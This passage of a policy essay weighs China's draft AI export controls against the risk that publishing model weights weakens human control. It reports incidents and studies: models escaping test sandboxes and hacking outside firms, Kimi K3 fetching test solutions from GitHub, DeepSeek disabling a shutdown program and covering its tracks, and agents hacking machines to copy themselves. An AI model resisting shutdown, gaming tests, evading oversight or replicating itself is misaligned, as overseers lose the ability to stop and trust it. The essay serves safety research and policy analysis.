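People who already use a published Chinese model could keep using it, because the exemption protects existing releases. Customers of Chinese APIs could also keep their access, at least to models outside the prohibited class. This would preserve the cheap services that many users in developing countries rely on.

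Licensing would mainly burden people waiting for the next model. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes uncertainty among Indian companies that build on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba about which future weights they will get, where they may run them and on what commercial terms. A software company can adjust to automatic licences that take ten working days, but if MOFCOM can hold an application indefinitely, the company would be unwise to promise a customer a product that depends on an unreleased Chinese model.

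Licensing would also make it more important where a model runs. MOFCOM counts installing a restricted model on servers abroad as an export, but offers an automatic licence if the developer uses its own overseas cloud. Alibaba already has one, so it could use the automatic licence for a model whose weights are not yet public. Z.ai sells access to its models through American providers, including Amazon Web Services, and might need an ordinary licence to offer such a model through them. Foreign customers would then have another reason to choose a Chinese cloud.

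The promise of easier terms for WAICO members could also make access depend on a user's country. It seems to apply to private transfers and joint projects, since non-members can also use a model that anyone can download. A ministry in a member state might receive technical help or unpublished weights that a ministry elsewhere could not. MOFCOM has not explained how large the advantage would be.

ChinaTalk points out that developers have an incentive to publish before the final catalogue takes effect, because anything already public is exempt. Foreign users might get some models sooner as a result. But a company that rushes to release a 3-trillion-parameter model on Hugging Face before the deadline has less time to test it, and hospitals and banks have less time to prepare their defenses against it.

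## Whether open release raises the risk of losing control

Chinese institutions disagree about whether loss of control is a reason to keep a model's weights private. According to Colville, MOFCOM's draft would ban exporting AI that is highly successful at replicating itself or escaping from sandboxes. DeepSeek lists loss of control as one of four risks that can stop a model from being downloaded. But Tse and colleagues leave it off their list of risks for open-weight models because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

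Part of the disagreement comes from merging the claim that a model has a dangerous tendency or ability, such as disabling software meant to shut it down, with the claim that publishing its weights adds to the danger. If a model would escape just as easily from its developer's own servers, withholding the weights would not solve the problem, and the developer should perhaps not run the model at all. DeepSeek's policy mainly covers tendencies and abilities, while Tse and colleagues doubt only that publication adds to the danger. Their framework still suspends the release of any model that crosses a red line for loss of control, so both documents could prevent the same model's weights from being published.

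### How publication could weaken control

As with misuse, the developer of an openly released agent cannot withdraw or repair every copy. If the agent sometimes ignores an order to stop, a corrected version helps only operators who hear about the fault, believe it matters and install the correction. A firm that has built a product on the old version may not want to switch.

Users can also remove a model's trained restraint, even without malicious intent. For example, a firm might retrain a model to finish long jobs without asking questions and unintentionally teach it to continue when someone tells it to stop.

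Publishing a model's weights also puts more people in charge of controlling it. Thousands of organisations can run agents on downloaded weights, and no outsider knows which ones gave an agent too many permissions or left it unattended. Customers of a closed model can be just as careless, but its developer can notice strange activity and cut off their access.

Finally, an AI system would not have to steal its weights to copy itself if they were already public. A closed model would have to get its weights off the developer's guarded servers before it could run anywhere else. An agent that runs on open weights usually has them on the same machine, and it can download them again from a public site.

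Tse and colleagues recognize some of these risks but class them as accidents. Their examples include safety training that wears away during ordinary retraining, and flaws that spread from one popular model to many products, such as an ability to game the monitoring that operators rely on after deployment. An agent that games its monitors is at least partway to escaping human control. Their account of accidents therefore gives a good reason to expect that publication makes loss of control more likely, though they may be right that nobody has measured the effect.

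### Why closed models may be the greater worry

The most capable systems appear first inside companies, often months before the public can use them. UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the latest closed models. To escape human control, an AI system would probably need abilities that open models don't yet have.

In a discussion of tests by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, the podcaster Wiblin writes that rogue AI activity inside an AI company is no longer a purely theoretical concern. David Rein looked for weaknesses from inside Anthropic and found several that a model could exploit. He also found frontier models "comically bad" at some parts of the job.

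The best-known incidents of 2026 involved closed models too. In July, two OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) explains that OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally prevent attacks. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments and hacked outside organisations.

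After an incident in its own cyber tests, UK AISI said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It said the incident was not an escape, because it had deliberately allowed internet access. It also said it had tested the models with their cyber filters off, and that their developers do not offer them to the public in that form.

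These incidents show that developers can lose control of a model even when its weights are private, but they are poor evidence that open models are safer. The companies knew about the incidents because they or their partners could examine records of what the models had done. Someone who loses track of an agent running at home may have no such records and no reason to tell anyone. The test conditions are also less unusual for open models, since anyone can run a downloaded model with internet access and no external filters.

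OpenAI could also switch its two models off, which it could not have done if they had been running on strangers' computers.

Open weights help researchers find dangerous tendencies in models. Direct access is especially useful for studying loss of control because, as Tse and colleagues note, frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass ordinary tests, but a researcher who can see its internal activity has some chance of noticing the problem. Private access under contract would give some researchers the same chance.

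### The Kimi K3 incident

In August 2026 an American company, Frontier Security, reported that Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment. Frontier ran the test itself using Inspect, software that UK AISI makes freely available for testing AI models. UK AISI says it had no part in the work. Some news reports, including an article by Ding and Anderson for Bloomberg three months later, wrongly described the environment as UK AISI's.

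*Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) gives both sides of the dispute that followed the test. Frontier wanted to see how well K3 could do defensive security tasks, and expected the environment to block outside access. K3 did not attack anyone, but it reached GitHub, a code-sharing site, downloaded the test's official files and searched them for solutions. Frontier calls this specification gaming, which means pursuing the score instead of doing the task as intended.

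UK AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible". It said users are responsible for configuring Inspect, and that Frontier had provided no evidence of a fault in the software. Frontier replied that it had not intentionally allowed internet access. Its chief executive, Yaron Singer, agrees that the environment had a leak, but thinks K3's use of the leak suggests the model lacks the restraint of rival models.

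Singer concludes more than the test shows. The press accounts do not mention Frontier testing a closed model in the same faulty environment, so they do not show that one would have acted differently. Frontier warns that other capable models will look for similar leaks, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). If that is true, K3 behaved much as a closed model would have, and the incident is evidence of a tendency that many models share.

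Frontier's point about availability is stronger. The American models in the earlier incidents were unreleased, or testers had lowered their safeguards, whereas anyone could already download K3. The incident also shows the danger of having many operators. Even a security company set up a test environment that failed to confine the model, and a small firm with no security staff could easily make the same mistake.

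### The DeepSeek shutdown test

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published a more systematic test on 26 October 2026. The group put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 through 34 evaluations of whether an agent would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, describes this as an unusual case of a Chinese group publicly assessing a Chinese model. Fangcun took no money, computing power or special access from DeepSeek.

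*Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes one evaluation of how a model responds to being shut down. The model solved a series of mathematics problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, it received a warning that starting the next problem would trigger a program that ended its work. It could accept this or interfere with the program.

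The model disabled the shutdown program in 39 per cent of trials when it received only the warning, and in 2.56 per cent when it also received an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

The large difference suggests that the model usually follows a clear order to stop, but gives too much weight to finishing its task when there is no such order. The researchers do not claim that it consciously tried to stay alive. Even so, if the 2.56 per cent rate carried over to real use, an operator who told a thousand such agents to stop could expect about 26 to interfere, which would be a high failure rate for an off switch.

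During a long task, the model also stopped another AI agent's program to free memory, despite an instruction to leave that program alone. In other trials, it got around restrictions and left so little trace that a check after the task might have missed it. It still did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including those on blackmail, dangerous tools and explicit permission to shut it down.

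The results' main weakness is that the model often seemed to detect that it was in a test, so it might behave better or worse in ordinary use. A simulated computer with a few files is also much simpler than a company's network, where an agent would usually lack permission to change the software that controls it.

The test measures a tendency and does not directly measure the effect of publication, because Fangcun used DeepSeek's API and never compared the hosted model with a downloaded copy. But the effect of the instruction suggests how publication could matter. DeepSeek could retrain its hosted model to treat every shutdown warning as an order, but anyone still running an older copy would have to remember to give the order. The effect could be large for a popular model, and V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release, according to Fangcun, and processed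 about 33.6 trillion tokens there.

### Self-replication tests

An agent replicates itself when it sets up a complete working copy of its weights and software on another machine without human supervision. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on tests of frontier models, uses much the same definition. It adds that an agent might keep copying itself despite instructions not to spread. Once copies exist on several machines, switching off one machine no longer stops the system.

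UK AISI's RepliBench, an earlier set of tests, divided replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, installing them on a new machine, and staying there for a long time. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five frontier models and found no credible threat of replication, though the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly.

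Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole process in a single run. They work with Palisade Research, an American AI safety group. They told each agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and install a working model on it. The open-weight agents copied themselves. The closed agents had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of an Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, to copy.

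| Agent | What it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open) | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | The Qwen3.5 model | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | The Qwen3.5 model | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |

Claude Opus 4.6 was by far the best at the task, which supports the view that dangerous abilities appear first in closed models. But it had a model to copy only because Alibaba had published one. In some successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, though nobody had suggested it. Open weights can therefore contribute to a loss of control that begins with a closed model.

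The two columns of results also give a rough idea of how much trained refusal lowers a model's success rate. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs. If a user retrained it to stop refusing, its success rate would presumably rise from 7 per cent towards 19 per cent. GPT-5.4 also refused more than half the time, but its customers cannot retrain the original weights themselves.

In a further experiment, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B once and left it alone. It copied itself to three more machines in succession, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

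The agents in these tests were following instructions, so the results measure ability rather than tendency. Air and colleagues report that UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as the models' measured ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Other researchers have provoked such attempts, and in one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate themselves under operational pressure. A person can also order an open model to spread, which would be misuse and could lead to loss of control if that person lost track of the copies.

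The targets were also easy to attack. Each computer had no working defences and one simple weakness, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such environments to "soft jelly". He expects a company with even moderate monitoring to notice someone moving 100 GB of weights across its network.

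O'Reilly's objection is stronger for larger models. The weights in the Palisade tests took up about 119 GB. Kimi K3's are roughly 13 times as large, so few machines on the internet could hold a copy, and the transfer would be hard to hide. Smaller models are easier to move and hide but usually worse at breaking into other machines.

A rule that covered only the largest models would miss the smaller open models that now replicate most easily, and whose weights are already public. The rule might still slow the development of their successors, because developers can improve small models by distilling large ones.

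On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported newer tests of whether models could spread across household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes, which often have poor security. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests, from which Anthropic had removed some of the security steps. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* adds that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the tests to complete the sequence.

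Anthropic estimated that a model small enough to run on cheap devices could copy itself by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its past rate. That forecast depends on a trend in simplified tests, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones. Anthropic did not predict that such models would soon spread widely. If they do appear, it expects them to spread slowly, which would give defenders some time, though there would be no central place to switch them off.

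Chinese developers have reduced their models' hacking skills, which may also help here, because an agent that cannot break into other machines has fewer places to copy itself. Fangcun's founder, Xiaojian Li, told Ding and Anderson that removing material that teaches such skills from training strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness. He added that no existing method eliminates a model's risk.

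### What comparison would isolate the effect of publication

None of these tests compares the same model under open and closed release. Fangcun examined a hosted model, Frontier examined one that was already public, and Air and colleagues compared different models from different companies. If K3 misbehaves more often than Claude, the cause may be Moonshot's training rather than its decision to release the model openly.

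A proper comparison would use the same model and tasks and vary only the form of release. In the laboratory, researchers could test a model as released and after ordinary retraining, each with and without a developer who monitors it and can intervene. The results would show how much of the model's restraint users can remove by retraining it and how much control developers give up by publishing it.

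The comparison would also have to continue after someone found a fault. If a model disables its shutdown program in 39 of every 100 warned runs, whether hosted or downloaded, the two forms of release are equally dangerous at first. Suppose the developer then issues a correction that reduces the figure to 2, but a third of the people with copies never install it. A month later, the hosted agents would fail in 2 of every 100 runs and the downloaded ones in about 14, if all operators use their agents equally. Publication would therefore add about 12 failures per 100 runs. The figures for the correction are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones by checking how quickly hosting companies and other willing operators replace a faulty version.

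Staged releases also let researchers compare the same model before and after its weights are published. Z.ai, for example, sold access to GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Researchers could count failures of control per thousand hours of agent work on Z.ai's service and on downloaded copies. They would need operators to share their records, and those who volunteered would probably be more careful than average, which would make open release look safer than it is. Researchers would also need to allow for differences in the tasks, because people may choose private copies for unusual or sensitive work.

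The comparison would be fairer to open release if it subtracted the danger that other downloadable models would pose anyway. It should also count the faults that outsiders find because they have the weights, including those that help developers fix other models. A release could make the released model harder to control and still reduce the total risk if researchers learned enough from it about controlling the next one.

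Much of this work can be done now, with models that cannot yet do great damage. Tse and colleagues are waiting for evidence before they add loss of control to their list. If nobody runs the comparison, that evidence may come from an accident involving released copies that nobody can withdraw.

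## Whether the texts reconcile openness with safeguards

China's international texts contain no instruction on whether a Chinese developer should publish a model's weights if researchers were to show that doing so made the model harder to control. People who study Chinese AI policy offer four explanations for this gap: Beijing has not resolved the conflict between openness and safeguards, it leaves the dangers to domestic regulators, it finds the ambiguity useful, or it is changing its position as Chinese models improve. Most of them hold more than one of these views.

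### A conflict without a rule

The simplest reading is that the drafters wanted both openness and control but never decided what should happen when the two conflict. The best evidence is that the texts mostly discuss them separately. "Control" is also too vague a term to resolve the conflict. Arcesati, who heads the technology programme at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, points out that "controllability" recurs in Chinese AI policy but can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A Chinese-made model that is good at breaking into networks would meet the preference for domestic technology while threatening cybersecurity.

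She adds that an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech in Shanghai, leans towards a wider meaning of control, in which people keep their own judgement and power as AI spreads. In that sense, a doctor who runs a downloaded model and makes the final diagnosis herself is in control, even if a criminal elsewhere is misusing the same weights.

Costigan finds a similar problem in China's promise of both national sovereignty over AI and equality between countries, which she expects Beijing to face severe obstacles in applying. Taiwan, for instance, is building a language model from Taiwanese data to rely less on Chinese ones, and she doubts that Beijing would support this, despite its repeated calls for respect for other cultures. This is the same kind of promise, one that holds until it conflicts with something Beijing wants more, though her example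 does not concern dangerous models.

Some Chinese scholars would reject the premise that openness and safety conflict. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report, Yao et al. (2026) describe "a new stage characterized by equal emphasis on development and security". They argue that AI will serve shared development only if countries can, among other things, "establish corresponding foundations for safety governance".

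That argument is convincing for most models, since a clinic will use a diagnostic tool more if it trusts it. It doesn't resolve the case of a model that is both very useful to the clinic and very good at attacking its computers. Yao et al. also recommend "drawing clear red lines on security issues", which could settle such a case, but someone would first have to draw a line for published weights.

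A stronger objection is that Beijing has answered the question in practice. Webster notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that observers have predicted Chinese companies would be forced to close their models ever since DeepSeek released R1, yet the open releases have continued. Sheehan and Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judged in October 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in rhetoric and practice. The unwritten rule may therefore be that companies can publish unless an official objects, which would leave developers guessing what might prompt an objection.

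### Access abroad, precautions at home

International declarations rarely include technical conditions, so their absence may mean only that other officials are responsible for writing them. The timing of two documents in September 2025 supports this. TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework during the country's annual cybersecurity week. The following week, China presented an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative" at the UN General Assembly, which Sheehan and Singer describe as a relatively vague call for other countries to spread AI through their economies as China does.

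The domestic document was more frank, warning that open-source models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. They conclude that it was written mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, who can turn it into rules quickly. Within four months of publishing version 1.0, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content are already in force. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks.

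More recent texts address the release of models directly. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes Beijing as speaking "not with one voice". Xi attached no conditions to his support for open source, while the planning commission wants sharing to come with compliance systems. The standards committee has started work on rules for releasing and reusing open models. Of the official statements, MOFCOM's October statement on its draft, which Global Times reported, comes closest to reconciling openness with safeguards, because it promises easy licences for open-source work alongside controls on dangerous cyber technology.

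So far, though, the domestic safeguards are weak. Version 2.0's technical remedy for the dangers of open models is stronger assessment of the security flaws they pass on to other products. That could protect a bank that builds on Qwen, but it would not stop anyone from training a malicious model. Sheehan and Singer call the remedy unsatisfying.

Version 3.0 lists more alarming risks, including models that improve themselves, but it too is only guidance. In the Indian Express article *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao contrasts this guidance with China's binding rules, which cover AI services for the public in mainland China. Those rules do not cover uploads to foreign sites.

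The draft rules from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) would cover uploading open models. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the options under discussion in the summer ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Automatic licences for open release are near the lighter end of that range. Unless the final rules add a safety test, the officials responsible for managing the risks of open release will mostly just record the releases.

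The two audiences also overlap more than this reading suggests. TC260 publishes its framework in both Chinese and English, and wrote the first version to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi raised loss of control at an international conference, where he would have talked only about access if the two messages were strictly divided by audience.

### Ambiguity as leverage

A less charitable explanation is that the vagueness suits Beijing. Free models win users abroad, and broad words such as "controllable" let officials restrict a later model without breaking a promise. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, a column on MOFCOM's draft, Thorbecke argues that Beijing "isn’t shutting off the outflow now, but is making clear that it can".

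Schaefer, who directs technology policy research at Trivium China, calls the popularity of Chinese open models a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning the chips, cloud services and software that go with the models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares this with Huawei's earlier strategy in telecoms.

Richer countries depend on Chinese models too. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model and partly funded by a government programme, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen. The article also warns that an institution like WAICO, which can spread a resource, "can also meter it". MOFCOM's use of the export catalogue also fits this reading. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains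 that in recent years the catalogue has mainly listed technologies that give China power over other countries because it dominates their production, such as rare earth processing.

Published weights give a government little leverage, however. Rakuten can keep using DeepSeek V3 whatever Beijing decides, so Beijing could apply pressure only through future models and services that run on Chinese servers. A government that wanted to make other countries dependent would do better to offer cheap API access and keep the weights private.

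Both the openness and the retreats from it also have less calculating explanations. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes support for open weights as a hedge against American bans on exporting computing hardware, a motive that requires no plan to close the models later. When Alibaba closed its best models in the spring, Thorbecke (2026) attributed the decision to costs and a price war, and pointed out that ByteDance had never opened its own. She called DeepSeek's next release the real test of whether the open tradition would last, and DeepSeek then published V4's weights. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models. They might not admit to such pressure, but their releases are consistent with what they said.

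Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, claims that China's generosity with its models "was always temporary". He cites meetings that officials held with AI companies in 2026, which show that Beijing was considering limits by then but not that it had planned them from the start. Arcesati, more cautiously, finds it unclear whether the talk of export limits comes from real concern about AI escaping control or from worry about losing Chinese know-how. The vague wording would serve either purpose, whether or not anyone designed it to.

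### A position that is changing

Lu, who directs work on technology and geopolitics at the consultancy Eurasia Group, writes that while Chinese models lagged, decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate their applications. She says Beijing takes more interest in the risks now that the models are approaching the frontier, partly because it needs to engage with other countries' concerns to be credible as a leader.

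Lu's evidence is how prominently AI safety features in Xi's speeches. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end or mention it briefly alongside other topics. In Shanghai, Xi prominently discussed AI's "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生), meaning those that arise within the technology and those that follow from its use, and the need for early warning. He had also spoken about AI safety at some length at a science conference a few days earlier. Arcesati notes that Xi had also raised loss of control at a Politburo study session in January, but he was speaking about future technologies in general.

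Later events fit Lu's account. Within five months of the speech, TC260 had expanded its list of frontier risks, MOFCOM had proposed to ban exports of certain cyber technologies, and DeepSeek had accepted that it might have to keep some models closed. In July, Schaefer predicted similar changes, including more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish, even though Xi was not ready to give up open source.

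Still, the language on control is not entirely new. China was already calling for AI to remain "always under human control" in 2023, when its models were well behind. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the developers of underlying models. Officials also allow the open release of the strongest models. The Jamestown Foundation reports that when Moonshot announced K3, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released openly.

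Yao et al. describe almost the opposite trend worldwide. They write that in national AI policies since 2025, "security-related issues have relatively weakened in emphasis" as governments compete for growth. Their report covers more than China, but it was prepared for the same Shanghai conference and is hard to reconcile with a sudden sense of urgency among Chinese policy experts. The change may also be greater for misuse than for loss of control. Asia Society judges that proposals about AI escaping human control are unlikely to gain support in China, and that joint work against people who use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons has better prospects.

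### What each reading predicts

The readings overlap but lead to different expectations. Most of the predictions below are inferences from the analysts' reasoning, not forecasts the analysts made.

| Reading | Next international text | Next frontier release |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing has not resolved the conflict | Praises openness and calls for control, again with no rule for release | Each company decides for itself, and two companies with equally dangerous models may decide differently |
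| Domestic regulators handle the danger | Stays general, or refers to each country's own rules | A domestic test or licence decides, and the result is the same for every foreign user |
| The ambiguity is useful | Keeps its safety terms broad and offers better access to partner countries | Access depends on trade disputes or the user's country more than on test results |
| The position is changing | Discusses the risks of open models directly and proposes tests or thresholds | The strongest models come out later than before, with reduced abilities, or not at all |

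We would learn very little if a Chinese company kept its next flagship model closed, since the company might just want to charge for it. In July, Webster suggested two better signs on the Transpacifica site: closed-only models from companies that used to publish their best work, and indications that open models contain limits the government required. The second would be more informative, because a company has no commercial reason to attribute its own restrictions to the state.

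Suppose Moonshot trains a successor to K3 that can break into well-defended networks, and the weights stay private. If officials refused permission after testing the model, and would refuse it for every destination, domestic regulation would explain why the weights weren't released. If hospitals in WAICO countries received the weights while equally careful hospitals elsewhere did not, the view that China uses access as leverage would look much stronger. If Moonshot made the decision alone and Alibaba published a similar model a week later, the conflict between openness and safeguards would remain unresolved.

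The final version of MOFCOM's catalogue may provide an earlier test. If applicants must submit results on dangerous abilities before receiving an automatic licence, that would support both Lu's account and the reading that domestic regulators handle the danger. If officials have broad discretion to delay a licence depending on the destination, that would support Thorbecke's account.

### What a reconciling clause would contain

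A clause that settled the conflict could be quite short. For example:

> Developers may publish a model's weights unless tests of the model with its safeguards removed show that it can take over a defended company network without human help. They report the results to the governments concerned before release. If the weights stay private, developing countries receive access to the model by other means, on equal terms.

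The threshold in this example is a fixed ability, because one based on a model's rank would loosen whenever a competitor published something stronger. A first version might cover only cyberattacks, where the public evidence is best so far, and add biology once researchers had better tests. *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026), by the researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, suggests that the United States and China could work towards shared standards for high-risk open weights, and possibly shared red lines.

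**Testing before release** raises the question of who does the testing. Loke and Casper think open weights suit cooperation between rivals unusually well, because researchers anywhere can inspect a published model and neither side has to trust the other. But they can do so only after publication, when a bad result can no longer stop the release. Such inspection would still help enforce the testing clause, since a company that understated its model's abilities would risk exposure within days. Before publication, an outside tester needs private access, and according to Zhao, current Chinese rules do not give independent evaluators a continuing role inside a laboratory.

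**The duty to report** would apply before release and again if someone found a serious fault afterwards. MOFCOM's interim registration is a kind of report, but it goes to a Chinese ministry and covers the recipient, use and value of the export. A hospital system in Kenya would need to know what the model can attack and when it will be released. The developer could disclose this and leave out how the attacks work, since those details would also help criminals.

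**Access when weights are withheld** would distinguish this clause from an ordinary export ban. Costigan thinks China's offer to protect developing countries from exclusion probably matters to their leaders, who could fairly object if they lost the strongest models and got nothing in return. The substitute could be cheap API access, smaller models trained on the large one's answers, or a copy for a trusted host in each region. People who defend hospitals and banks should get access first, since they have to keep up with their attackers.

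The clause would also need to guarantee that countries wouldn't suddenly lose access, such as by requiring a year's notice before any supplier withdrew it and a choice of at least two suppliers. Without that guarantee, countries would give up a model they could keep for one that Beijing or a company could take away, and the critics who warn of dependence would be right.

### What international bodies have taken up

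By December 2026 parts of such a clause were on international agendas, mostly without any specific link to open weights.

WAICO's purpose fits the access element best. Asia Society describes it as an infrastructure and capacity-building initiative for the Global South that runs parallel to the UN's work. The RCC's summary of the founding agreement lists support for open source among WAICO's functions, so the organisation could reasonably address what members should receive when a developer withholds a model. It seems less suited to setting a threshold, because none of its founding members is a major Western democracy and its rules would not bind the American companies that usually develop new capabilities first.

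According to Yao et al., the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts and a mandate to provide independent assessments. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments exchange views and try to align their policies, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and discussed the Panel's preliminary findings. More detailed assessments are to follow. The Panel could supply evidence for a threshold, for instance by assessing what altered copies of open models can do, and the Dialogue could discuss where to set it. Neither body's mandate lets it require a company to test its model, so governments would have to create that duty themselves.

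The United States and China have come closest to discussing the misuse of open models directly. Loke and Casper cite American media reports that the May summit in Beijing was due to cover the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, along with autonomous weapons and unexpected behaviour by AI systems, though neither government has confirmed this. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, with the next round planned for November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

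Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports the aims that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave for the talks before President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that month: preventing misunderstandings, sharing best practices for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and alerting each other to serious incidents. Two of these aims resemble elements of the clause, but none is specific to open weights. Shared testing methods would be much more useful for open models if they included tests on copies with the safeguards removed. If an altered copy of K3 attacked American hospitals, Washington could alert Beijing through the incident channel, but Moonshot could not switch the copy off.

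The meeting produced little on model release. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi again called for joint efforts to keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of it. A binding international threshold is therefore unlikely while Trump is president, although shared testing methods would not need a treaty.

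No outcome from the November round of the dialogue appears to have been published. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next"), an opinion article for the Chinese business news site Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri argues that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, and that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. If a model's weights are going to be put online, an agreement could make a difference only before that happens.
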